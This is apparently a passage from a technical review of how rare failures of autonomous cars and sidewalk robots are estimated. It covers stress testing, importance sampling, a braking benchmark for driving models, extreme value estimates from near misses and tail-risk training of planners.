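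Avoiding four of the nine collisions would have required braking harder than the truck's limit of 7 m/s². The researchers attribute the other five to the planner. The 94.6% and 3% figures don't measure how often the truck would crash on a road, because both methods choose the noise to cause crashes. The noise model also represented the upper limit of permitted sensor error, not the measured error of a real sensor.

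### Errors in the pedestrian model

Every rate from these methods depends on the everyday distribution. If one pedestrian in 200 hesitates, instead of one in 1,000, the true collision rate in the crosswalk example is five in a million. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. In Koren and colleagues' simulation, pedestrians keep a steady course on average, whatever the car does. The researchers acknowledge that real pedestrians may move differently depending on where the car is and whether they have noticed it.

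With importance sampling, a tester can correct a wrong assumption about how often pedestrians hesitate without running new simulations. If one in 200 pedestrians hesitates, but half do in the simulation, the weight for runs with hesitation becomes 0.005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.01, and the same 200,000 runs give the new estimate. The tester can therefore publish the collision rate for a range of assumptions. But reweighting can't correct how simulated pedestrians respond to the car, and those responses made a large difference to collision rates in the sidewalk simulator built from internet videos.

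Field data can test the model on events that are common enough to count. In the example above, subset simulation predicts a clearance below 1.4 m in one crossing out of 1,000. If the same car made 10,000 real crossings, about ten should be that close, and 40 would show that the model was wrong. Ten would support the model at 1.4 m, but the collision estimate also depends on the last three steps, for which there may be no field data. Estimating collision risk from recorded near misses is limited by the same lack of data.

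Song and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at one car company, who proposed 12 open questions about testing. How to validate a simulator's credibility was among the highest rated, at 4.2 out of 5 for importance and urgency.

### Missing a whole group of failures

A search can also keep finding one kind of collision and miss the rest. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) tested two cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. With the standard reward, the search mostly found one scenario, in which the first car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it. It found no cases in which a car was at fault for coming too close to a pedestrian. With a changed reward, it found four, in which the first car didn't brake enough.

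The omission is harder to notice when the aim is to estimate a rate. Suppose the car in the crosswalk example also hits people who run straight out without hesitating, twice in every million crossings. The true rate is now three in a million. The 200,000 simulations include 100,000 pedestrians who don't hesitate, and there is an 82% chance that the car hits none of them. The estimate would then still be about one in a million, with a reported error of 10%. If the car did hit one of them, that collision would have a weight of about 2, and the estimate would jump to 11 in a million.

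One safeguard is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the runs from the everyday distribution. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the assurance company DNV, explains how this limits the damage from a badly chosen q. If half of the runs are everyday, no weight can exceed 2. The crosswalk example is already close to such a mixture, so the safeguard prevents huge weights but doesn't guarantee that the runs will include the runners.

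A cautious tester would therefore report an upper limit as well as an estimate. If 100,000 runs with pedestrians who don't hesitate produce no collisions, the rule of three only rules out a collision rate above 30 in a million for that group, which is 30 times the estimate for all pedestrians. Importance sampling gives a precise estimate for failures the tester thought to look for, but a much weaker limit on others.

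*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), the research behind DNV's article, calculates a formal upper limit of this sort. It fits a statistical model to test results to find the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, then concentrates tests there. For a simulated car following another and for a drone, DNV reports tighter limits than plain testing gave. DNV says the limits hold only if the simulator and the distribution of everyday conditions are realistic enough.

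Subset simulation can miss failures too. If none of the first 1,000 pedestrians runs, small changes to walkers may never produce a runner, especially if pedestrians at speeds between walking and running all keep a wide clearance. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling to handle several separate groups of failures. The combination should help when the first sample contains a few members of each group.

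### Too many rare situations to list

All of these methods start with a written scenario. Developers collect scenarios in catalogues, but Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that no catalogue can be complete. Each unusual situation is unlikely, but there are so many that their combined risk is substantial. His team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Ordinary things can also change meaning in combination. For example, a person holding the pole of a fixed stop sign may be waiting to cross, while a person holding up a stop sign on a loose pole is directing traffic.

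Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each occurring once in ten million crossings. Together they occur once in 1,000 crossings. After a million crossings, a fleet will have encountered about 950 of these kinds. If the developer fixes all of those, more than 90% of the risk remains.

Testers usually measure how much of the range of possible scenarios their tests cover. Ten parameters with ten values each have ten billion combinations, but a few hundred well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. Those tests would catch a car that fails when a pedestrian wears a yellow coat in the rain, but could miss one that fails only when it is also dusk. Coverage also applies only to the listed parameters, so if clothing colour isn't listed, the tests can reach full coverage without varying it.

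ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and developers following it should reduce the unknown hazardous ones. How much reduction is enough remains unsettled. Half of the 12 questions that practitioners raised in Song and colleagues' study concerned completeness, including which coverage measures to use. Of the 17 relevant papers the reviewers selected, 16 were about generating dangerous scenarios and only one was about completeness.

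Field data are more useful here, because a developer can use them to estimate the total frequency of unseen situations without listing them. A method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing divides the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once by the number of observations. In the example, about 905 kinds would have appeared once in a million crossings, which gives an estimate of 0.09%. This matches the true share of crossings that would involve a new kind. The method assumes that the streets don't change and that someone recognises each new kind when it appears.

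Koopman thinks developers should aim to catch enough situations for the remaining risk to be acceptable, and he doubts that they are close. He points out that robotaxi companies already rely on remote staff to help with unfamiliar situations, but says that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, while a car at a crosswalk may have only two seconds.

### ReactBench-AD: seeing a pedestrian and not braking

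A more hopeful reply is that a car doesn't need a different response for every situation, because braking hard works in many of them. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent driving models have learned to brake hard when needed. Of the six models tested, Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive were built on vision-and-language networks, while DriveWAM and SimWAM were built on networks that generate video.

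The benchmark adds a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car to camera images from real driving scenes. It places each object where the recorded car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 s later, a delay called the look-ahead time. At 30 km/h, a look-ahead time of 2.0 s puts the object 16.7 m away, and the car can stop in 4.3 m by braking at 8 m/s². A look-ahead time of 0.5 s puts the object only 4.2 m away, slightly too close for the car to stop in time. Across the benchmark, braking could prevent a collision in every scene at look-ahead times of 1.0 s or more, but in only about three quarters of scenes at 0.5 s.

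Each model planned the next 4 s twice, with and without the inserted object. Nothing else in the images changed, so any difference between the plans was a response to the object. The table shows the percentage of plans that were safe with a standing pedestrian in the way.

| Model | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 21.8 | 38.0 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 8.8 | 18.1 |
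| DriveWAM | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The Alpamayo figures come from 1,045 scenes similar to those models' training data, and the other models' figures come from 3,228 NAVSIM scenes. The Alpamayo models were safe about 23% of the time at 2.0 s on the NAVSIM scenes, where the camera inputs were less familiar to them. Most models had similar results with crossing pedestrians, but Alpamayo 2 did twice as well with them at 2.0 s, possibly because a crossing pedestrian can walk out of the car's path if the car slows a little.

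Failure to detect the pedestrian explains little of this. A standard object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the images. The Alpamayo models also write a short explanation before planning a path. In the vast majority of pedestrian scenes, the explanation mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but most of the planned paths didn't slow down enough. When the researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's explanation with an instruction to stop immediately, the model still hit the object in more than half of the scenes. For Alpamayo 2, replacing the explanation made almost no difference. A written explanation that mentions a pedestrian is therefore poor evidence that the car will brake.

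With stationary cars, however, recognition was part of the problem. The explanations described them as stationary in only 33% of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24% for Alpamayo 2.

The inserted objects weren't fully realistic, so the researchers also used real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed reported to the model. The three models that use a single camera frame produced no safe plans at 0.5 or 1.0 s. At 1.5 s, when moderate braking would have been enough, at most 1% of their plans were safe. These results make unrealistic images an unlikely explanation for the failures, although the test didn't involve real pedestrians.

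Training for better benchmark scores seemed to make ReCogDrive's reactions to pedestrians worse. Over three stages of training, its NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 90.8. At low speeds and a 2.0 s look-ahead, seeing a standing pedestrian added 5.0 percentage points to the model's share of safe plans after the first stage, but only 0.6 after the last.

The researchers then retrained the part of ReCogDrive that plans its path. Trial-and-error training was unpromising because the model almost never braked hard enough to earn a reward, so they gave it examples of correct braking in 11,742 edited scenes. They added equal numbers of unedited scenes and scenes with the object off to one side. Seeing an object now raised the share of safe plans by 41.4 percentage points, up from 0.5, while the NAVSIM score fell from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also braked for animals, which weren't in the new training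 data, and its share of safe plans in the real scenes rose from 6.8% to 54.2%.

This supports the idea that a few well-learned responses can cover many unlisted situations, at least when the right response is to brake. Like adaptive stress testing, the benchmark doesn't measure how often collisions happen in everyday driving, because every edited scene contains a hazard. It also scores a single plan, while a moving car replans continually and might brake harder a moment later. But at a look-ahead time of 1.0 s, the car has little time to replan, and even the best model's first plan was unsafe for about 95% of the standing pedestrians.

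## Estimating collision risk from near misses

Collision rates estimated from simulation depend on how realistically the simulated pedestrians behave. With extreme value theory, analysts can instead estimate the rate from real encounters. Sensors record thousands of crossings in which nobody is hit, and analysts use the closest encounters to estimate how often a crossing would end in a collision. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record.

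*Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017) explains that without near-miss estimates, driverless cars would have to drive very long distances to show that their collisions are rare enough. These estimates also need no crash records, as *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) points out, so a developer can make them before anyone has been hurt.

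### Fitting the tail

Suppose a car's sensors record 10,000 encounters with pedestrians who cross its path, and software calculates the post-encroachment time (PET) of each. A PET of zero means one party reaches the crossing point just as the other leaves it, so it counts as a collision. The record contains no collisions, but 200 encounters (2%) have a PET below 1.5 s.

The threshold approach keeps those 200 near misses and ignores the rest. For each one, it takes the shortfall y, which is how far the PET falls below 1.5 s. It then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the shortfalls:

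P(shortfall greater than y) = (1 + ξ × y ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, controls how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer. The shape, ξ, controls how common the very closest encounters are. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each further tenth of a second of shortfall cuts the number of near misses by the same proportion. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at a shortfall of σ ÷ |ξ|, and the model gives anything closer a probability of zero. If ξ is positive, very close encounters are more common than in the other two cases.

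One reason to use this formula is that if the shortfalls below 1.5 s follow it, so do the shortfalls below any stricter threshold, with the same shape and a new scale. For example, with a shape of −0.1 and a scale of 0.3, moving the threshold to 1.0 s changes the scale to 0.25. No other family of curves has this property. A theorem from the 1970s also shows that for most common distributions, the values beyond a threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold becomes more extreme, but it doesn't establish whether 1.5 s is extreme enough.

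A loose threshold includes ordinary crossings that don't belong to the tail, while a strict one leaves too few near misses to fit. Analysts usually plot the fitted shape against many thresholds and look for a range where it stays roughly constant. Alozi (2023), in *Steering the Future*, compared three such plots for one set of crossings and chose 1.85 s. Reading these plots involves judgment, and *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) focuses on estimating the threshold statistically.

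The block-maxima approach needs no threshold. It divides the recording into blocks, such as ten-minute periods, and keeps only the closest encounter in each. The generalized extreme value distribution describes how those closest encounters vary. Keeping one encounter per block reduces the number of near misses that share a cause, but it discards every other near miss in a busy block and keeps a harmless encounter from a quiet one. The resulting collision probability is per block, so converting it to a rate per encounter requires a count of encounters.

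### How much depends on the shape

In the example, suppose the scale is 0.3 s and the shape is −0.1. A collision is a shortfall of 1.5 s, so the formula gives (1 − 0.1 × 1.5 ÷ 0.3)^10, or 0.5^10, which is about 0.001. Since 2% of encounters are near misses, the collision probability per encounter is 0.02 × 0.001, or about 2 in 100,000. The table repeats the calculation for other shapes.

| Shape | Near misses below 0.9 s, out of 200 | Near misses below 0.6 s, out of 200 | Collisions per 100,000 encounters |
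|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 27 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 15 | 35 |

The shape parameters give similar numbers of near misses below 0.9 s, where there are data, but very different collision rates. A shape parameter of −0.2 implies that collisions are impossible, which is not credible for a car on a street.

With 200 near misses, the standard error of the shape would be about 0.06, so a true value of −0.1 could easily be estimated as −0.2 or 0. Allowing for uncertainty in both the scale and the shape, a rough 95% interval for the collision probability runs from 0.1 to 30 in 100,000. The rule of three gives the same upper limit from the absence of collisions in 10,000 encounters alone. In this example, the near misses provide a best estimate, which the collision-free record could not, but they do not lower the upper limit.

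With 2,000 near misses from 100,000 encounters, the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 4.6 in 100,000. This assumes the encounters are independent and the curve holds down to zero.

### Estimates from driverless-car sensors

Alozi applied the threshold approach to recordings by Motional and Lyft test cars in Boston, Singapore and Palo Alto. The cars drove themselves most of the time. In 5.5 hours and 129 km, they had 726 conflicts with pedestrians, which Alozi defined as encounters with a PET or time to collision (TTC) below 5 s. The models estimated 4 to 5.5 pedestrian collisions per million km. Adding covariates (measured factors such as speed and turning direction) lowered the estimates to between 2.3 and 3.7.

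Even the lowest of these rates looks high. Cruise's cars drove five million miles (8 million km) before injuring a pedestrian. At 2.3 collisions per million km, they would have hit about 18 in that distance. The gap is large, although some collisions cause no injury, and the cities and software were different.

To check the method, Alozi also applied it to 6,072 conflicts between pedestrians and human-driven cars at six intersections in Bellevue, Washington, and compared the estimates with five years of crash records. For one intersection, the model without covariates estimated 1.1 collisions, with an interval from 0 to 48.5, and the city had recorded two. Across all six, it estimated about two, and the city had recorded five. Alozi considers the match reasonable, but the interval for that one intersection is so wide that almost any crash count would fall within it.

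The published figures for the first intersection also suggest that the match is an accident of the calculation. Of its 889 conflicts, 118 had a PET below the threshold of 1.55 s. With the fitted scale of 0.547 and shape of −0.203, PET would reach zero in about 1.5% of those 118. Multiplying 118 ÷ 889 by 1.5% gives the 0.2% collision risk that Alozi reports. This is a risk per conflict, so about 1.7 collisions should have occurred among the 889 recorded conflicts, even though the cameras recorded only 83.6 hours at all six intersections combined.

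Alozi's formula scales the risk from the recording time to five years but leaves out the number of conflicts. Including that number would raise the estimate from 1.1 collisions to about 1,000. The method chapter gives the same formula for the driverless cars. Multiplying even the lowest estimate for those cars by the 183 conflicts that had a PET gives about 420 collisions per million km, or one every 2,400 km, which is not credible. Either the closest conflicts do not lead to collisions in the way the fitted curve implies, or errors in the measured positions produced many of the smallest PETs.

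The Bellevue result is also sensitive to the shape parameter. With the scale fixed, changing the shape by one standard error (0.095) lowers the share of near misses that reach zero from 1.5% to 0.2% in one direction and raises it to 3.4% in the other.

In *A Corridor-Level Pedestrian Crash Risk Assessment Framework Using Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Data*, Singh (2023) used recordings from Argo's driverless cars on Alton Road in Miami Beach. Singh found 581 conflicts in 474 clips of 11 seconds each, fitted both kinds of model, and compared their estimates with the pedestrian crashes recorded from 2014 to 2020. Both models estimated the crashes well, but the block-maxima model was more accurate.

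This result is better than Bellevue's, but it doesn't test driverless cars. The conflicts could involve any vehicle within 200 m of the sensors, and the crash records cover all drivers on the road. Argo had also selected the clips for difficult and unusual behaviour. The corridor's 6,533 clips total about 20 hours, and scaling such an unusual sample up to seven years should overestimate crashes unless another error offsets the bias.

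The smallest PET was 1.2 s, so the models had no data between that value and a collision at 0 s. Singh treated each clip as a block, so the average block contained only 1.2 conflicts. Block maxima theory concerns the most extreme of many values, but most blocks here can have had only one.

*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) also used Argo's Miami recordings, covering 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard. It estimated the short-term risk of vehicles hitting each other or the kerb, and did not include pedestrians. Its reported scores for predictive accuracy were 0.75 to 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score measures how well a model ranks moments from safer to riskier, so overestimating every risk a thousandfold would not change it.

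### Better evidence from fixed cameras

The method has a longer record at ordinary intersections. Alozi describes a 2006 study by Songchitruksa and Tarko that recorded eight hours of traffic at signalised intersections and found a promising correlation between estimated and recorded right-angle crashes. They concluded that three to six weeks of observation could be about as informative as four years of crash data. Singh cites a study of three intersections in Queensland in which estimated pedestrian crashes closely matched recorded ones. Estimates from field data at ten intersections in Shanghai worked well for rear-end crashes but less well for crossing crashes, which are more like a car hitting a pedestrian.

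The method may be more reliable for comparisons than for absolute rates, because much of the error cancels out if the fitted curve is wrong in the same way before and after a change. *Using Extreme Value Theory to Evaluate the Leading Pedestrian Interval* (Hewett, Fawcett and colleagues, 2023) studied traffic signals that let pedestrians start crossing a few seconds before cars may turn. It compared PETs before and after the change, with other sites as controls, and adjusted for near misses that cluster in time. An earlier study in Vancouver, which Alozi cites, estimated that these signals reduced serious conflicts by 18% to 21%. A robot developer could similarly compare two software versions on the same streets, provided that the update doesn't introduce a new kind of failure.

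### Whether pedestrians treat automated vehicles differently

A model fitted to human-driven cars may not apply to automated cars if people behave differently around them. Alozi's review describes a study of 22 hours of video from Greece and France, in which pedestrians left more space beside an automated shuttle than beside other vehicles. Two experiments on closed roads found no significant effect on pedestrian safety.

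The most direct comparison in these reviews is by Beauchamp and colleagues (2022), who filmed automated shuttles in Quebec for 70 hours and compared their encounters with those of human-driven vehicles on similar paths. Singh reports that the shuttles drove more slowly, accelerated more gently and behaved more safely overall. But these shuttles were slow and unusual-looking, and a human driver at the same speed might have done as well. The results are weak evidence about an ordinary-looking car in traffic, and even weaker evidence about a knee-high robot on a sidewalk. People may also become less careful around these machines with familiarity, so near misses from the first months of a service may not represent later ones.

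### Distance, time or probability

Salah and colleagues conclude that no single surrogate measure is valid for every kind of conflict. Post-encroachment time (PET) can miss conflicts that involve hard braking. If a car stops just short of a pedestrian and drives on three seconds after she has gone, the PET is about 3 s and the encounter looks safe. Time to collision (TTC) would catch that case, but it depends on a forecast of how the car and pedestrian will move. Only 35 of Alozi's 726 conflicts qualified on both measures, so the shortest PETs and the shortest TTCs come mostly from different encounters.

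TTC also misses people who aren't yet on a collision course. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures on simulated accidents. TTC was right 99% of the time when it flagged a pedestrian as critical, but it flagged only 3% of the critical pedestrians. The 3% is low partly because one of the paper's two labelling methods counted anyone who could reach the car's path by suddenly changing direction. The paper's own measure found 45%, but it had an advantage under those labels because it also draws a zone around everywhere the pedestrian could go.

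A third option is to estimate the probability of a collision directly. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (Tourki, Prevel and colleagues, 2025) does this for a camera vest that warns blind people about obstacles. The model predicts the positions of the wearer and the obstacle as probability distributions that spread out over time. It adds up their overlap at each future moment, giving less weight to later moments because the two may already have collided or avoided each other.

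The researchers compared this risk model with distance and TTC. An ideal warning begins 3 s before an object comes within 1 m of the wearer. Each method's score is the overlap between its warnings and the ideal ones, so both missed and false warnings reduce it.

| Input | Risk model (%) | TTC (%) | Distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulated positions | 87 | 84 | 69 |
| Real cameras, unprocessed tracks | 21 | 18 | 28 |
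| Real cameras, smoothed tracks and warnings | 67 | 51 | 51 |

Distance was clearly the worst measure when positions were exact, but the best when they were noisy. This is because it doesn't use velocity, which the software calculates by comparing positions between frames, turning small position errors into large velocity errors. In a separate test with artificial noise, the risk model's score fell fastest as position errors grew, but was least affected when the tracker confused two objects. The researchers tuned all three methods for their best performance and don't describe a separate test set, so the scores may be somewhat high. The scores also measure how well each method predicts a close approach, not a collision.

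A consistent error in position can affect an extreme value estimate more than a random one. Suppose a robot's software places the rear edge of a pedestrian's body 0.3 m too far back. At 1.4 m/s, she appears to leave each spot 0.21 s late, so every PET is 0.21 s too short. In the earlier example with a shape of zero, this error alone raises the estimated collision rate from 13 to 27 in 100,000. Singh's data had this weakness because the recordings gave only the centre of each person and vehicle, so Singh had to assume standard sizes.

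### Collisions that don't start as near misses

Extreme value theory assumes that safe crossings, near misses and collisions lie on one continuous scale. This is plausible when the cause of a collision is timing. For example, a driver who usually leaves a gap of 2 s will sometimes leave 1 s, and very occasionally none.

In many near misses, however, somebody avoided a collision by braking or jumping back in time. A collision can happen because nobody did, and the reason nobody did may not appear in any of the near misses. The discarded position histories in Tempe and the pedestrian thrown in front of the Cruise car in San Francisco were both reasons of this kind.

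Suppose a robot's ordinary timing errors cause 2 collisions in 100,000 encounters, and an estimate based on logged near misses gets this rate right. The robot also fails to detect one pedestrian in 10,000 and hits half of them, which adds 5 collisions in 100,000. A log of 10,000 encounters has a 37% chance of containing no undetected pedestrian. In that case, the estimate would still be 2 in 100,000, while the true rate is 7 in 100,000.

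More data won't solve this if the log comes from the robot's own detections. A person the robot never detected has no recorded position, so there is no PET for that encounter, however close the robot came. In Taiwo and Ekechi's test on the Hotel scene, people with no position estimate accounted for most of the missed danger.

Defenders of the method have some good replies. One is that they can fit separate curves to different kinds of conflict. Alozi cites a study that estimated crashes more accurately by modeling rear-end and side-impact conflicts separately than by using a single model. Another is that pedestrians also avoid collisions. If a robot fails to detect a woman and she steps aside at the last moment, the near miss has the same cause as a collision would have had, and a second sensor could record it.

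The studies whose estimates match crash records also show that a continuous scale from near misses to collisions can work, approximately. But those records mostly come from human drivers, whose lapses of attention vary by degrees. Software can brake correctly for thousands of pedestrians and then not respond at all to one in an unusual coat. Near misses are therefore reasonable evidence about how a robot handles people it has detected, but they can't replace a separate estimate of how often it fails to detect someone.

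### What a sidewalk robot operator would have to log

An operator would need to log every encounter, including the uneventful ones, because the method depends on knowing what share of encounters fall below the threshold. Saving only the clips that staff find interesting would repeat the problem with Argo's recordings.

A robot that follows someone or passes alongside them has no post-encroachment time (PET), because their paths don't cross. Each log entry should therefore also include the minimum clearance, the closing speed at that moment, and the lowest time to collision (TTC), with the definition of TTC used. Clearance is harder to interpret on a sidewalk because people choose to squeeze past a slow robot. A pass at 0.2 m may be routine on a path 1.5 m wide but alarming on one 4 m wide, so the log should also include the path width.

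For each encounter, the operator should record who slowed down or moved aside, the estimated error in both positions, and the dimensions assumed for the person's body. The sensors' clocks need to agree, since a drift of 0.2 s matters as much as the 0.3 m error in the example above. The operator should also log the software version, place, light and weather, so that an analyst can fit separate curves or add covariates.

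Encounters that share a cause need a common label so that analysts don't treat them as independent. Alozi counted a group crossing together as one event and used the last person who passed in front of the car to represent it.

Collecting enough encounters is much easier than finding the pedestrians the robots failed to detect. Fifty robots with 200 encounters each per day would reach 100,000 in ten days. To find missed pedestrians, someone would have to review a random sample of video from a separate camera, without seeing the robots' detections. If reviewers checked 3,000 encounters and found no missed pedestrian, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the rate of missed detections, which is still 50 times the collision rate in the example with a shape of −0.1.

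## Planners trained against the worst cases

Simulated searches and near-miss counts measure rare failures after engineers have built a planner. Engineers can also try to prevent such failures by training the planner to reduce its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of its worst fraction of cases. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this on eight simulated tasks in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. This training often worked when the task was to run without speeding, but never when it was to steer around hazards.

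### A limit on the worst tenth

In these tasks, a robot learns by reinforcement learning over episodes of up to 1,000 steps and gets one cost point for each step at which it breaks a safety rule. The limit is 25 points per episode, which standard methods apply to the mean cost over all episodes. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and also applied the limit to the mean cost of the ten highest-cost episodes.

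In the four locomotion tasks, simulated legged bodies must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. In the four navigation tasks, a small robot must reach a goal, press buttons or push a box among hazards, in a new layout each time. None of the tasks includes pedestrians.

The researchers' own method, OQ-SAC, predicts 16 levels of future cost for each action, from mild to severe, and penalises the average of the four highest, which are the worst 25% of predicted outcomes. The test measures the worst 10% of actual episodes. SAC-Lagrangian, a standard method, penalises the mean cost and raises the penalty while the mean is over the limit. The table gives averages over three training runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d. Return is the total reward for doing the task, and its scale differs between tasks.

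| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC mean cost | OQ-SAC worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 597 |
| Hopper (locomotion) | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 97 |
| Ant (locomotion) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d (locomotion) | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | 475 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 | 99 | 397 | 245 |
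| CarButton1 (navigation) | −0.7 | 88 | 468 | 331 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 76 |

On PointPush1, the box-pushing task, OQ-SAC's mean cost over 100 episodes was 20, which was within the limit, but its worst ten episodes averaged 204, about eight times the limit. Those ten episodes account for nearly all of the total cost. Allowing for rounding, the other 90 averaged less than 0.2 points each. The robot therefore broke almost no rules in nine episodes out of ten, but in the rest it collected enough points, on average, to have been breaking a rule for a fifth of the time.

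The robot also wasn't useful, with a return of about zero, and no method earned more than 0.6 on this task. Only two other navigation results in the paper met the limit on average but exceeded it in the tail, and both also had low returns. The rest exceeded the limit even on average, so the paper's title describes a minority of its navigation results.

The cost is also a poor measure of harm to pedestrians, because it counts how long a violation lasts, not how severe it is. A robot that hit someone for one step in every episode would have a worst-10% mean of 1 and pass easily.

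### Why running was easier than steering

OQ-SAC met the limit in every training run on three of the four locomotion tasks. On Walker2d it met the limit in four of five runs, and the fifth had a worst-10% mean of 28.3. But training against the worst cases was probably not the reason for these results. When Tetteh and Fleming changed the penalty to cover the mean of all 16 predicted levels, OQ-SAC still met the limit in all three runs on both HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. In a test with a single random seed, SAC-Lagrangian also met the limit on both tasks when its training target was 5 or 10 points instead of 25. WCSAC, an existing method that penalises the worst 10% directly, still had a worst-10% mean of 180 on Hopper.

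For navigation, the researchers tried four stricter approaches on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. The first estimated which situations still allowed a safe continuation, the second gave the policy its remaining cost budget as an input, the third set the penalty from the ten latest episodes, and the fourth predicted the tail of the cost distribution separately for each situation. As the penalties grew, return fell toward zero, but on PointGoal1 the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130. This evidence comes from 38 training runs with one seed each, and only some of them were given the full 100-episode test.

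Tetteh and Fleming argue that a policy's tail can be controlled when the policy reliably produces episodes that are both safe and productive. OQ-SAC kept within the limit in 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with high returns. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of test episodes were safe and had high returns.

This explanation is partly circular, because passing the test requires most episodes to be safe. If the worst ten of 100 episodes average 25 or less, at least one of those ten must be within the limit, so at least 91 of the 100 are. Training found such policies only for locomotion, plausibly because a robot can always obey a speed limit by slowing down, while a hazard may lie between it and the goal. The researchers suggest something similar, but acknowledge that every task with a controlled tail was a locomotion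 task, so their data can't separate the effect of task type from that of the pattern of costs.

They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, again with one seed.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit (%) | Mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63 | 397.2 |

Apart from the odd result with two hazards, more hazards meant a worse tail. The two-hazard policy had the most safe episodes but still failed badly because a few episodes had such high costs. The researchers used the same penalty weight throughout. A heavier penalty might have brought the one-hazard tail under 25, which would have been good evidence against a general barrier in navigation.

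### Ten episodes are a small sample

Each training run's worst-10% figure is the mean of its ten worst episodes out of 100. Suppose a policy goes badly wrong in 5% of episodes, with a cost of 400 points in each and zero in the rest. The true mean of its worst 10% is 200. About 90% of 100-episode tests will include between two and eight bad episodes, so the estimate could easily be as low as 80 or as high as 320. Differences between training runs add more variation. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC's three runs had a standard deviation of 139 around their mean of 204.

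Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, prove an upper limit on this kind of sampling error:

error ≤ (B ÷ α) × √(ln(2m ÷ δ) ÷ 2N)

Here B is the largest possible loss, α is the tail fraction, m is the number of options compared and N is the number of samples. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. For one policy, a 10% tail, 100 episodes and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.36 × B, which is larger than any possible error, so it is useless. Reducing it to a tenth of B takes about 18,400 episodes. The equivalent limit for an ordinary mean is not divided by α, so 184 episodes would be enough. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because the limit has to hold for every possible distribution of losses.

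The worst 10% of episodes is also too broad a group to reveal the rarest failures. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes, scoring 400 points when it does, has a true worst-10% mean of only 4, so it meets this limit. A test of 100 episodes would include no failure about 90% of the time.

### RCSP: the worst fraction of imagined futures

Han and Zhu's planner uses CVaR to choose each motion instead of to train a policy. It is meant for robots that enter a gap just before a moving obstacle closes it. The planner keeps a short list of ways an obstacle might move, such as standing still, continuing at a constant speed, yielding or pushing ahead. It gives more weight to those that best predicted the latest observations, and draws a set of possible futures from the weighted list. It then simulates each candidate speed and turn in every future and calculates

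score = mean progress − λ × mean risk in the worst fraction of futures

where λ sets how much risk counts against progress. A separate safety filter checks the winning command for clearance over a short horizon and can replace it.

Han and Zhu argue against planning for the single worst future, because one freak sample could then decide the whole score and make the robot brake or take a long detour. With 100 futures and a 10% tail, a freak future has only a tenth of the weight in the risk term. The single worst future also tends to get worse as the computer draws more samples, so a faster computer could make the robot more cautious. Averaging over all futures, by contrast, gives a rare dangerous one too little weight.

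The researchers ran each method 60 times in two simulated bottlenecks. RCSP reached the goal every time without a collision, which by the rule of three is compatible with a collision rate of up to 5%. A version that used mean risk instead of tail risk had one collision in 60 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version that kept tail risk but dropped the safety filter collided in 28 runs. The filter seems to have prevented most of the collisions, although the paper credits both the filter and the use of tail risk.

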